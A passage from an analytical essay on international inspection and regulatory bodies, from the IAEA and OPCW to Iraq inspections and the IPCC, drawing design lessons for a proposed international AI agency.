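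The two accounts lead to different predictions about individual countries. If promotion biases inspectors, they should be more lenient, and slower to follow up anomalies, in countries that receive a lot of assistance or plan to buy many reactors than in countries with similar nuclear activities but no such ties. If promotion helps inspectors gain access, countries should accept more intrusive inspections after assistance arrives and resist them after it is cut. The Additional Protocol of 1997 is a natural test because it gives inspectors wider access and states can refuse it. Researchers would have to account for how the agency chooses whom to help, since governments that already cooperate may attract more assistance.

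Both effects could be real, so their relative size matters. Suppose that 190 states accept inspections with assistance and only 150 would without it. If violations are equally common in all of them, promotion could make inspectors miss about a fifth of the violations they would otherwise catch before the agency caught fewer overall. The figure of 150 is invented, and the assumption of equal violations favors the case for promotion, because a government planning a bomb is probably harder to win over with cancer equipment than one that wants only electricity. In June 1994 the Board suspended most assistance to North Korea, which left the agency within days.

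A treaty can attract wide membership without promotion on this scale. The treaty banning chemical weapons has 193 members, although its inspection body has only a modest programme of technical help and no duty to spread the chemical industry. The treaty gives countries a different reason to join, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with those that stay outside. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty itself promises members access to peaceful technology, so a separate aid agency could keep that promise while another body carried out inspections.

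The record supports the claim that promoting nuclear technology helped build the IAEA and gave its early members a reason to stay. There is little evidence that promotion now makes inspectors more lenient, or that they would lose access without it.

### Regulators that lost the duty to promote

National governments have less need of such a bargain because they can compel a company to accept inspectors without offering it anything in return. This removes the main argument for having one body both promote and police a technology, and several legislatures have concluded that a different body should handle promotion.

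The oldest example is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which a 1954 law required both to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to license its reactors. The commission's reputation suffered most in a dispute over emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. At public hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind its rules. Critics accused the commission of playing down such doubts to protect the industry. The 1973 oil embargo then gave politicians another reason for reform, because President Nixon wanted one agency to take charge of energy research.

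Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate energy research agency took over reactor development and nuclear weapons.

It is hard to show that the split itself made safety decisions stricter. The old commission had already tightened the disputed cooling rule in December 1973, lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Most of the new regulator's staff and rules came from the old commission. The new regulator did order five reactors to close in March 1979, at considerable expense to their owners, after engineers found an error in the calculations of how the reactors' pipes would withstand an earthquake. The accident at Three Mile Island began two weeks later. The presidential commission that investigated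 it, led by John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

Staff brought old habits into the new organisation, and politicians can bring back old aims. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. This is weaker than a duty to promote nuclear energy, but it is a step towards one.

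In 1996 Congress changed the wording of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) mandate but left the organisation alone. The agency had a duty to promote civil aviation as well as to keep it safe. In May of that year, a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida after a fire in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. Senior officials publicly defended the airline's safety in the days after the crash, and critics blamed the agency's double role. That October, Congress removed promotion from the FAA's main list of priorities and put safety first. The legislators who settled the final text said they wanted to address a public perception of conflict and didn't expect the FAA to change its organisation or functions.

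The FAA did toughen one relevant rule in 1998, when it required smoke detectors and fire suppression in cargo holds like ValuJet's. Before the crash, it had rejected a recommendation to do this as too expensive. But 110 deaths had made refusing politically harder, and the agency might well have reversed itself under the old wording.

A later case suggests that the change in wording achieved little. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 the majority staff of the House of Representatives' transport committee reported that the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their technical experts at Boeing's urging. The agency had lost its promotional priority more than 20 years earlier, but it still depended on the company for expertise, which a change of mandate could not supply.

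Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011, three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi power station. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and described collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. It found that by 2006 the regulator and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its power. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions to do so.

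There was evidence that the safety staff themselves had promoted nuclear projects they were responsible for judging, which went well beyond tolerating weak safety measures. In 2011 power companies disclosed that the agency had asked them, some years earlier, to get supporters to speak up at public meetings about the projects.

In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission attached to the environment ministry but independent in its decisions. The law that created the authority restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

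The evidence of changed decisions is stronger here. In 2013 the new authority introduced stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents, and applied them to existing reactors as well as new ones. By the end of 2024 only 14 reactors had restarted. That November the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it couldn't rule out an active fault beneath the building. It had never formally rejected a restart before, and the reactor's owner had spent years pressing for approval.

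Even so, Japan's standards, regulator and public opinion all changed at about the same time, and courts and local governments delayed some restarts too. Pressure from the promotional side also returned. In 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactors' working lives out of the safety law and into a law that the industry ministry administers. The authority's commissioners had approved the change by four to one, and its staff had earlier held private discussions with ministry officials.

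In all three cases, reform followed a crisis, and public blame after a crisis can make a regulator stricter even if its mandate doesn't change. To isolate the effect of removing the duty to promote, researchers would need a regulator that lost the duty without a crisis, or one that kept it after a similar disaster. The FAA's experience suggests that deleting a word from a statute does little, but Japan's makes it likely that full separation helps, especially where the promoter also employed the regulator.

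None of the reforms separated assessment from enforcement. The 1974 Act gave the US nuclear regulator its own research office, so the people who studied reactor accidents worked in the same organisation as those who could close reactors. The FAA continued to assess aircraft, certify them and punish violations. Japan combined the two tasks more closely. Before Fukushima, a separate Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed the regulator's work and advised the government. The reform abolished it and passed its functions to the new authority, which also absorbed a technical support organisation in 2014.

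These cases are therefore evidence about separating promotion from policing. They are only indirectly relevant to scientific assessment, because they show that a regulator can keep its own scientists and still become tougher once it no longer serves the body that promotes the industry.

### The "IAEA for AI"

Proposals for an international AI agency often start from the IAEA, and some deliberately copy its double mandate. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes an agency that would promote research and share the benefits of AI while also developing safeguards and monitoring compliance. Only countries that complied with the safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, list possible institutions in which one body would provide access to the technology and another would set rules.

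Belfield defends the comparison by arguing that training the largest models takes huge data centres and a steady supply of specialised chips, which inspectors could track somewhat as they track uranium. The chips may even be easier to control. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive nuclear goods on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for concentrated computing power. Nuclear controls do not face this problem, because nobody has found a way to make a nuclear weapon without uranium or plutonium.

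*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the main objections to doing so. AI has uses throughout the economy, while a nuclear weapon is a narrow military technology. Software is harder to detect than a reactor. Private companies lead AI research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably.

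Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can give people concepts for describing rivalry between states, help them avoid approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The literature she reviews uses the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, for some of these purposes. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, on one reading because it would have locked in the American lead. Countries that are behind in AI could reject an agreement written by those ahead for the same reason.

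Hatz's defence is persuasive in showing that the IAEA is a useful source of warnings, but it doesn't establish that an AI agency should copy its design. The imperfect match between nuclear technology and AI matters a good deal for the double mandate, because an agency that uses benefits to attract members needs to offer something they can't easily get elsewhere. The IAEA found this difficult even in 1957. Fischer records that countries importing reactors generally found it simpler, and just as cheap, to deal directly with the manufacturer, so the agency's planned role as a supplier mostly disappeared. An AI agency that offered access to models would face the same competition from companies already selling them. Chips would be a stronger inducement while they remain scarce, but the few governments and firms that control the supply would have to agree to allocate them according to the agency's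 findings.

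## Turning inspectors' findings into accusations

If an AI agency allocated chips according to its findings, a country would lose its supply after a bad finding and would have strong reason to call the agency biased. Arms-control inspectors have worked under this kind of pressure for decades. They measure things like the uranium on a swab or the strength of a tremor, and governments may later cite the results to justify sanctions or war. Four international systems have divided up the steps from measurement to penalty in different ways.

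| System | Who measures | Who names the culprit | Who judges | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors | No separate step, since each state answers for its own nuclear material | Board of Governors | Security Council, with minor penalties from the agency |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in Syria | Fact-finding mission | Nobody at first; a joint team with the UN from 2015 to 2017; an OPCW team since 2018 | Member states | Member states, by suspending rights; Security Council |
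| UN inspectors in Iraq | Two successive commissions, UNSCOM and UNMOVIC | No separate step | Security Council | Security Council; the United States and Britain also acted without it |
| Nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) | Monitoring stations and a data centre | Member states | Member states | Security Council |

Accused governments nearly always say that the inspectors are biased, so the complaint by itself is weak evidence of lost credibility. If inspectors are distrusted because they can punish, those who can only report should be distrusted less. If they are distrusted because their findings have consequences, distrust should grow with the severity of those consequences, even when another body imposes the penalty. If member governments merely dislike the result, the objections should come from the accused state and its allies, while experts with no interest in the outcome accept the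 evidence. The last two explanations are hard to tell apart, because governments mostly dislike findings that harm them.

### The IAEA's route to an accusation

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out how a finding becomes an accusation. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) breaks the procedure into five steps. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board then makes a formal finding, calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance, and reports the case to the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, notes that the Board must report any non-compliance it finds, but the Statute sets no deadline.

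The agency has little power to punish. Its Board can cut off assistance and ask for equipment back, and its members can suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, takes it to mean a serious breach, such as using nuclear material for a weapon or refusing to cooperate with inspectors. Inspectors are unlikely to find a bomb, so the diplomats who drafted the standard safeguards agreement let the Board act if the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Carlson adds that the Board can't treat every unexplained use as diversion. It needs enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not, and it must take the state's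 explanation seriously. But a state can't protect itself by keeping inspectors ignorant. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator act against a company that withheld its logs, without first proving what was in them.

Since 2003 the agency's staff have not felt obliged to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, approves, because this leaves the accusation to the Board and helps the staff keep a reputation for neutrality. Goldschmidt is more troubled by how the Board handled South Korea and Egypt. In 2004 and 2005 the Director General told the Board that both countries had failed to report nuclear material and experiments. South Korea's unreported experiments included enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Goldschmidt considers both countries clear cases of non-compliance, but the Board made no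 such finding about either.

He thinks politics dominated the South Korean decision. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and the Board had not yet made a formal finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse. South Korean officials also said their government had neither known of the experiments nor authorised them. They were disputing attribution, although a safeguards agreement binds the state whatever its scientists do.

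Libya's case shows how mild an accusation can be. Libya admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme, and in March 2004 the Board found it in non-compliance. But the Board reported this to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and praised Libya for cooperating. No sanctions followed, and by January 2008 Libya had a seat on the Security Council.

Iran has tried to exploit these inconsistencies in its defence. To remove them, Goldschmidt proposed that the Board treat any special report on a single country as a report of non-compliance unless the staff say otherwise. One objection is that the staff might then move awkward findings into the agency's annual report, where they would attract less notice. Theory predicts that staff will raise their threshold for reporting in this way when a report automatically triggers an accusation. Goldschmidt thought the risk low, because the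 staff would be ruined if a country they had covered for turned out to have a secret programme. Findlay, however, argues that no definition can make the process automatic, because the marginal cases are suspicious but not damning.

The South Korean and Egyptian cases partly support Findlay's division of labour. The Board received inspectors' detailed descriptions of the violations, but politics affected the label and the penalty. If inspectors had also had to choose the label, they might have been under pressure to leave out some of the detail.

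### Iran and the charge of a pretext

In 2019 the IAEA began asking Iran to explain uranium particles found at sites it had not declared. By May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, had concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three of them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* called the evidence of a breach compelling but "not revelatory", because most of it concerned a covert programme from before 2003.

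On 12 June 2025 the Board acted on the report. Its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), rests on two separate findings: that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 constitutes non-compliance, and that the agency can't verify that Iran has diverted no material to weapons. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Nineteen of its 35 members voted for the resolution, 11 abstained, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Iran responded at once by announcing a new enrichment plant, Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reported.

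Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined in. According to Dawn, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said Grossi's "absolutely biased report" had led to the resolution, which Israel then used as a "final pretext" for war. Grossi replied that the report "could hardly be a basis for military action" and that the agency had no indication of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon (News Sniffer, *UN watchdog report ‘hardly’ justification for attack on Iran*).

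It is not clear that Israel used the resolution in this way. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, mentions reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the vote. According to Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA’s credibility*, Israel did not use the resolution to justify the attack, but its foreign ministry welcomed the text as confirming a "systematic clandestine nuclear weapons programme". The resolution described an undeclared programme that had run until the early 2000s, and the Board had not confirmed a current one. An air campaign on that scale takes months to prepare, so the vote can hardly have caused the war, though it may have influenced the date or softened criticism abroad.

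Alvira distinguishes the staff's technical work from the Board's political decisions, and faults Iran for blurring the two. The distinction is sound, but it did little to protect the inspectors in practice. Iran depends on the same agency for both the technical work and the political decisions, and the Board can't make a finding without the inspectors' report.

The inspectors then lost most of their access, in stages and for more than one reason. The IAEA withdrew them by the end of June for their own safety (IAEA, 2025). Iran later let them back into many of the undamaged sites, but not the damaged ones. In November the Board passed another resolution, urging Iran to apply safeguards in full and account for its enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). This is the clearest sign that the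 Board's criticism hindered the inspectors, because no new attack had come between the agreement and its cancellation. How much the agreement would have achieved is uncertain. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the resolution's sponsors listed five meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026, at which the Board had given Iran more time instead of reporting it. They said that the inspectors "have done their job" and that the Board should now do the same. Murphy (2026) explains in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* that further action by the Security Council is unlikely because Russia and China can veto it.

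UN sanctions had already returned through a different procedure. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed a country that was party to it to restore the old sanctions without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this right in August 2025, and the sanctions came back the following month, although Iran, Russia and China deny that this was lawful. So neither the bombing nor the sanctions came through the procedure in Article XII.C.

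By November 2026 the inspectors knew very little about Iran's nuclear programme. Before the first attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they had not seen it since June 2025. They didn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had been due to visit on the day the bombing began. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only facility they had inspected in the latest quarter was the undamaged Bushehr power station.

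Iran said it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed, but couldn't discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Western governments call this stonewalling. Even if it is, a state that expects air strikes has reason to worry about who else will read the inspectors' notes.

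The agency's own power explains little of this, because Iran had much more to fear from bombs and sanctions than from losing technical assistance. Dislike explains some of it, since Iran also called its 2006 referral to the Security Council baseless, when nobody was bombing it. After the September 2026 vote, Iran's ambassador said the resolution had ruined confidence in the agency's "independence, impartiality, and credibility", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Other governments on the Board seem not to have lost confidence. Support for the Western resolutions rose from 19 votes to 23, and only Niger joined Russia and China in opposing the second. The comparison is rough, since the Board's membership changes every year, but it doesn't suggest that Iran's accusations had spread.

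The attacks and threats against Iran explain the inspectors' loss of access better than the finding of June 2025 does. Iran still admitted some inspectors after the finding and again after the first war, but it became much less willing as the attacks and threats continued.

### Naming the attacker in Syria

Nuclear inspectors seldom need to ask who is responsible, but in Syria's civil war several armed groups might have been responsible for a gas attack. In 2014 the OPCW, which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, set up a fact-finding mission to establish whether anyone had used them, but the mission had no authority to say who had.

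This restriction made the mission acceptable to Syria, which had agreed to cooperate with it, and to Syria's ally Russia. It also led to some strange reports. In September 2014 the mission concluded that somebody had used a toxic chemical "systematically and repeatedly" against three villages. Witnesses had described helicopters, which only the government was flying, but the inspectors could not draw any conclusion from that.

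In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a second body to name the perpetrators, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW and the UN ran together. By October 2016 it had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one with mustard gas. The Council renewed the Mechanism's mandate that November, again unanimously. But in February 2017, when Western governments proposed sanctions based on its findings, Russia and China vetoed them.

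In April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in response. Russia vetoed the mechanism's renewal on 24 October, two days before it was due to report on the attack. In its report, the mechanism blamed the Syrian government. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mechanism in November, and it closed.

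Russia complained that the investigators had never visited Khan Shaykhun and couldn't confirm how every sample had reached the laboratory. Both complaints had some merit, since the town was too dangerous to visit. But Russia cast its first veto before it could read the report, so flaws in the report can't have been the only reason. The mechanism had no power to punish anyone, and Russia had tolerated its earlier findings against the same government. More was now at stake, because an American president had shown that he would bomb Syria over chemical weapons.

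In June 2018 the OPCW's members then voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself name the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, a task that had belonged to a body dependent on the Security Council. The decision needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and no country could veto it. The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team, separate from the fact-finding mission but under the same Director-General. In April 2020 the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

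A year later, in April 2021, member states suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW after it missed a deadline to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Four years had passed since the attacks on Ltamenah. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, the Oman Observer reported. The OPCW had never imposed this penalty on a member before. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic.

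According to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), members set the suspension to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had done what the organisation had asked. The end of the punishment therefore depended on a technical report from the secretariat, which gave Syria a stronger motive to dispute the secretariat's work.

The OPCW did lose some access by naming the culprit. Syria refused to deal with the identification team, which had to rely on earlier samples, satellite images and witnesses outside the country. From the spring of 2021 Syria also denied a visa to a member of a different OPCW team that was checking its declared stocks, and formal talks between Syria and that team stalled for well over a year. Syria evidently didn't distinguish between separate teams inside one organisation, although it had obstructed the checks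 on its declaration long before it lost its vote.

Syria opened up only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government helped inspectors find weapons that Assad's had hidden, including 42 aerial bombs whose destruction OPCW teams verified in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The Executive Council had restored Syria's rights by consensus in July. The bombs are good evidence that the inspectors were right to doubt Syria's declaration. Neither approach seems to have changed Assad's behaviour much, since he hid weapons both before and after the OPCW began to name him.

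Attribution did produce a public record and a decision that no single government could block. Under the old arrangement, OPCW members had confirmation of a series of attacks but nobody to hold responsible for them.

### The Douma dispute

The worst damage to the OPCW's reputation came from an investigation that wasn't allowed to assign blame. On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. A week later, before the OPCW's fact-finding mission had reached the scene, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in retaliation. If the inspectors concluded that there had been no chemical attack, they would embarrass three of the organisation's most powerful members.

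In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The case centred on two gas cylinders, one found above a hole in a roof terrace and the other on a bed in a second building. If they had fallen from the air, the government was responsible, because the rebels had no aircraft. The inspectors were formally asking whether an attack had happened, but anyone could infer who had carried it out from their finding on how the cylinders got there.

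Two months later someone leaked an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had worked on the case. Henderson thought it more likely that somebody had placed the cylinders by hand. Another former inspector alleged that managers had removed important doubts from an early draft, including whether the victims' symptoms matched chlorine. Russia and Syria cited both claims as evidence that rebels had staged the attack.

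In February 2020, the OPCW published the results of its inquiry into the leaks. It said that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and had played only a minor supporting role, and that the other inspector had left the organisation before investigators did most of their analysis. Neither had seen all the evidence. Outside engineers had since examined how the cylinders fell and reached the opposite conclusion from Henderson's. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, stood by the report.

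This reply gave good reasons to trust the final analysis over the early one. It answered the complaint about procedure less well, because the inquiry dealt with breaches of confidentiality and the organisation never held an open scientific hearing for the dissenters. In January 2023 the identification team addressed the substance of the dispute. After reviewing 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, it concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name. It considered and rejected the theory that rebels had staged the scene. But nearly five years had passed since the attack, and the answer came from the organisation whose honesty was in question.

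The mission's powers can't explain the dispute, because it could neither accuse nor punish. Some of the criticism came from governments that disliked the result, but Henderson was an insider with relevant expertise, and his objection was about evidence. The stakes made the quarrel much louder than an ordinary disagreement between engineers, and may also have made managers less willing to air it. If the organisation had published the competing calculations side by side in 2019, Russia could have quoted them, but there would have been much less to leak.

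### Intelligence and inspection in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had much more forceful backing than the OPCW. The Security Council created it after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The Council also banned Iraq from selling oil until it had disarmed. UNSCOM couldn't lift the embargo, but its reports largely determined whether the Council would consider lifting it.

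Pressure from the Security Council got results. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents, and uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having. Without the Council's backing, inspectors probably would not have got into the buildings.

UNSCOM had no intelligence service and few staff of its own, so it borrowed both from governments. The United States lent it a spy plane, and several countries supplied experts and kept paying their salaries. Inspectors began listening to the Iraqi security services' radio traffic to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons. Those services also guarded President Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had taken over the eavesdropping and used UNSCOM's equipment for its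 own purposes.

By then inspections had ended. In December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating fully. At the same time, the IAEA told the Council that it had received the cooperation it needed for its own, different work. The United States and Britain began bombing while the Council was discussing the two reports, and some of their targets belonged to Iraq's security services. Iraq never let UNSCOM back, and the Council abolished it a year later.

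UNSCOM lost credibility because of its own conduct, not simply because it was powerful or disliked. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and many governments had dismissed this as an excuse, but the charge turned out to be partly true. UNSCOM relied on governments for staff and information, which allowed one of them to use a disarmament body for spying. An AI inspectorate that borrowed engineers from intelligence agencies or from a company's rivals would face the same suspicion, whether or not it could issue fines.

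The Council designed UNSCOM's successor with this in mind. Inspectors for the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC, were UN employees whose salaries came from Iraqi oil revenue. Its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence agencies but refused to trade information for them. UNMOVIC still depended on threats from others to get into Iraq. Iraq let the inspectors enter in November 2002, as American troops were gathering in the region, and Blix acknowledged that the military pressure had helped.

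Over the next four months UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It discovered that one type of Iraqi missile could fly further than the Council allowed, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. It found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Blix told the Council that Iraq hadn't accounted for weapons it once had, but warned that this did not prove they still existed. The IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries.

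American and British leaders treated the unaccounted-for weapons as a reason for war and did not want inspections to go on for more months. Their forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 without the Council's approval. A US-led search later found no stockpiles.

UNMOVIC's findings were therefore sounder than those of the governments that disregarded them. It had avoided UNSCOM's mistakes and left the judgement to the Council, but this couldn't sway governments that had already made up their minds. Its credibility with the American government suffered because its results were inconvenient. Its reputation has risen among historians and most other governments.

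Governments can also remove inconvenient officials. In April 2002 the United States persuaded OPCW members to dismiss its first Director-General, José Bustani, by 48 votes to seven with 43 abstentions. Bustani had been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and weakened the case for war. American officials said he had managed the organisation badly. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Separating scientists from judgement and punishment gives them little protection if member governments can still dismiss their director.

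### Leaving the judgement to states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty goes furthest in keeping scientists away from accusations. It has not come into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. But its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations record tremors, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles or gases. A data centre locates each event and filters out those that look clearly natural. Under the treaty, member states decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

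Member states can obtain the raw recordings as well as the data centre's analysis, so a government that doubts the analysis can have its own seismologists repeat it. This is an advantage over the Douma investigation, where outsiders had to take much of the evidence on trust.

The arrangement worked quickly when North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 12 February 2013. Member states had a first estimate of the explosion's time, place and size in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. The Security Council condemned it that day and tightened sanctions 23 days later. Radioactive xenon, the physical evidence that a blast is nuclear, only reached a station in Japan 55 days after the test. If a body had been required to prove that the blast was nuclear before anyone could act, the Council would have had to wait more than a month.

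North Korea's tests were easy to attribute, however. The tremors came from a known test site, North Korea boasted about the explosions, and none of its allies denied that they had happened. The stations were also outside the country, so it couldn't shut them down. The CTBTO's good reputation from these cases is weak evidence of how it would fare in a real dispute.

In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile-testing range killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. Within days several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data on radioactive particles. The CTBTO said so publicly, and Russia answered that sending the data was voluntary. The organisation had accused nobody and had no power to, but a member that feared what the measurements would reveal could still withhold them.

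In February 2026 an American official accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon in June 2020, which China denied. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion then, and that it could reliably detect blasts equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Floyd's statement was about measurements, but it inevitably weakened the American case, even though it couldn't rule out a smaller test. An on-site inspection might settle such a question, but inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's Executive Council would have to approve each one.

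Withholding attribution has therefore done the CTBTO little harm where the culprit was obvious, but it has left disputes unresolved where the culprit was unclear. It hurt the Syrian fact-finding mission more, because in a civil war governments mainly needed to know who had attacked. The culprit will often be unclear in AI incidents too, since several parties may have had the chance to remove a model's safeguards. Remote monitoring stations cannot record what happened inside the model, so investigators will need logs that belong to the companies under suspicion.

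## Keeping climate science apart from climate negotiations

The test-ban organisation gives governments measurements and leaves the conclusions to them. Climate scientists also publish conclusions, through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), while diplomats negotiate the response under a separate treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Governments negotiate the IPCC's most widely read pages line by line, and the UNFCCC can punish almost nobody, so the many people who picture independent scientists on one side and enforcers on the other are wrong about both.

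### Two bodies with mostly the same members

In December 1988 the UN General Assembly asked the new IPCC to assess the size, timing and effects of climate change, along with "realistic response strategies" (Keating, *Q&A*, 2026). This mandate to work on policy as well as science lasted for one report. Governments then gave the job of formulating policy responses to a new negotiating committee, which produced the UNFCCC in 1992, and kept the IPCC as a scientific adviser (*Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, 2025). The IPCC's principles (2013) now require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy".

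The IPCC mainly synthesizes research and doesn't check whether any particular country is keeping its promises. Every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, so largely the same governments sit in the IPCC and in the climate negotiations.

A committee of government delegates, the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, brings the IPCC's reports into the climate negotiations. Negotiators can also ask the IPCC for a special report on a particular subject, as UNFCCC's *Background* explains. The IPCC's first report helped to start the negotiations that led to the UNFCCC, and Keating notes that analysts credit its fifth, from 2013 and 2014, with informing the temperature goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement.

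Enforcement is much weaker. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target. A committee of 12 members promotes compliance, but it must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", according to a UNFCCC note on its design. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was harsher. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. Canada was on course to far exceed its limit and left the protocol in 2012, before any penalty applied.

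The IPCC is a poor test of whether scientific assessment should be separate from enforcement, because governments don't face fines over its findings. A finding that a government dislikes can only weaken its argument at the next round of talks.

### How governments approve a summary

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments decide whether to produce a report and agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and elected bureaux choose among the nominees. Experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second.

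Delegates then meet the authors to go through the summary for policymakers. The IPCC (2024) calls this step "approval", which means that governments agree on every line. The chapters underneath get only "acceptance": governments consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated the wording. The authors are there to make sure that each change to the summary fits the chapters. But the rules also allow changes to the accepted chapters where needed to match the summary, so the negotiated text can affect the scientific one.

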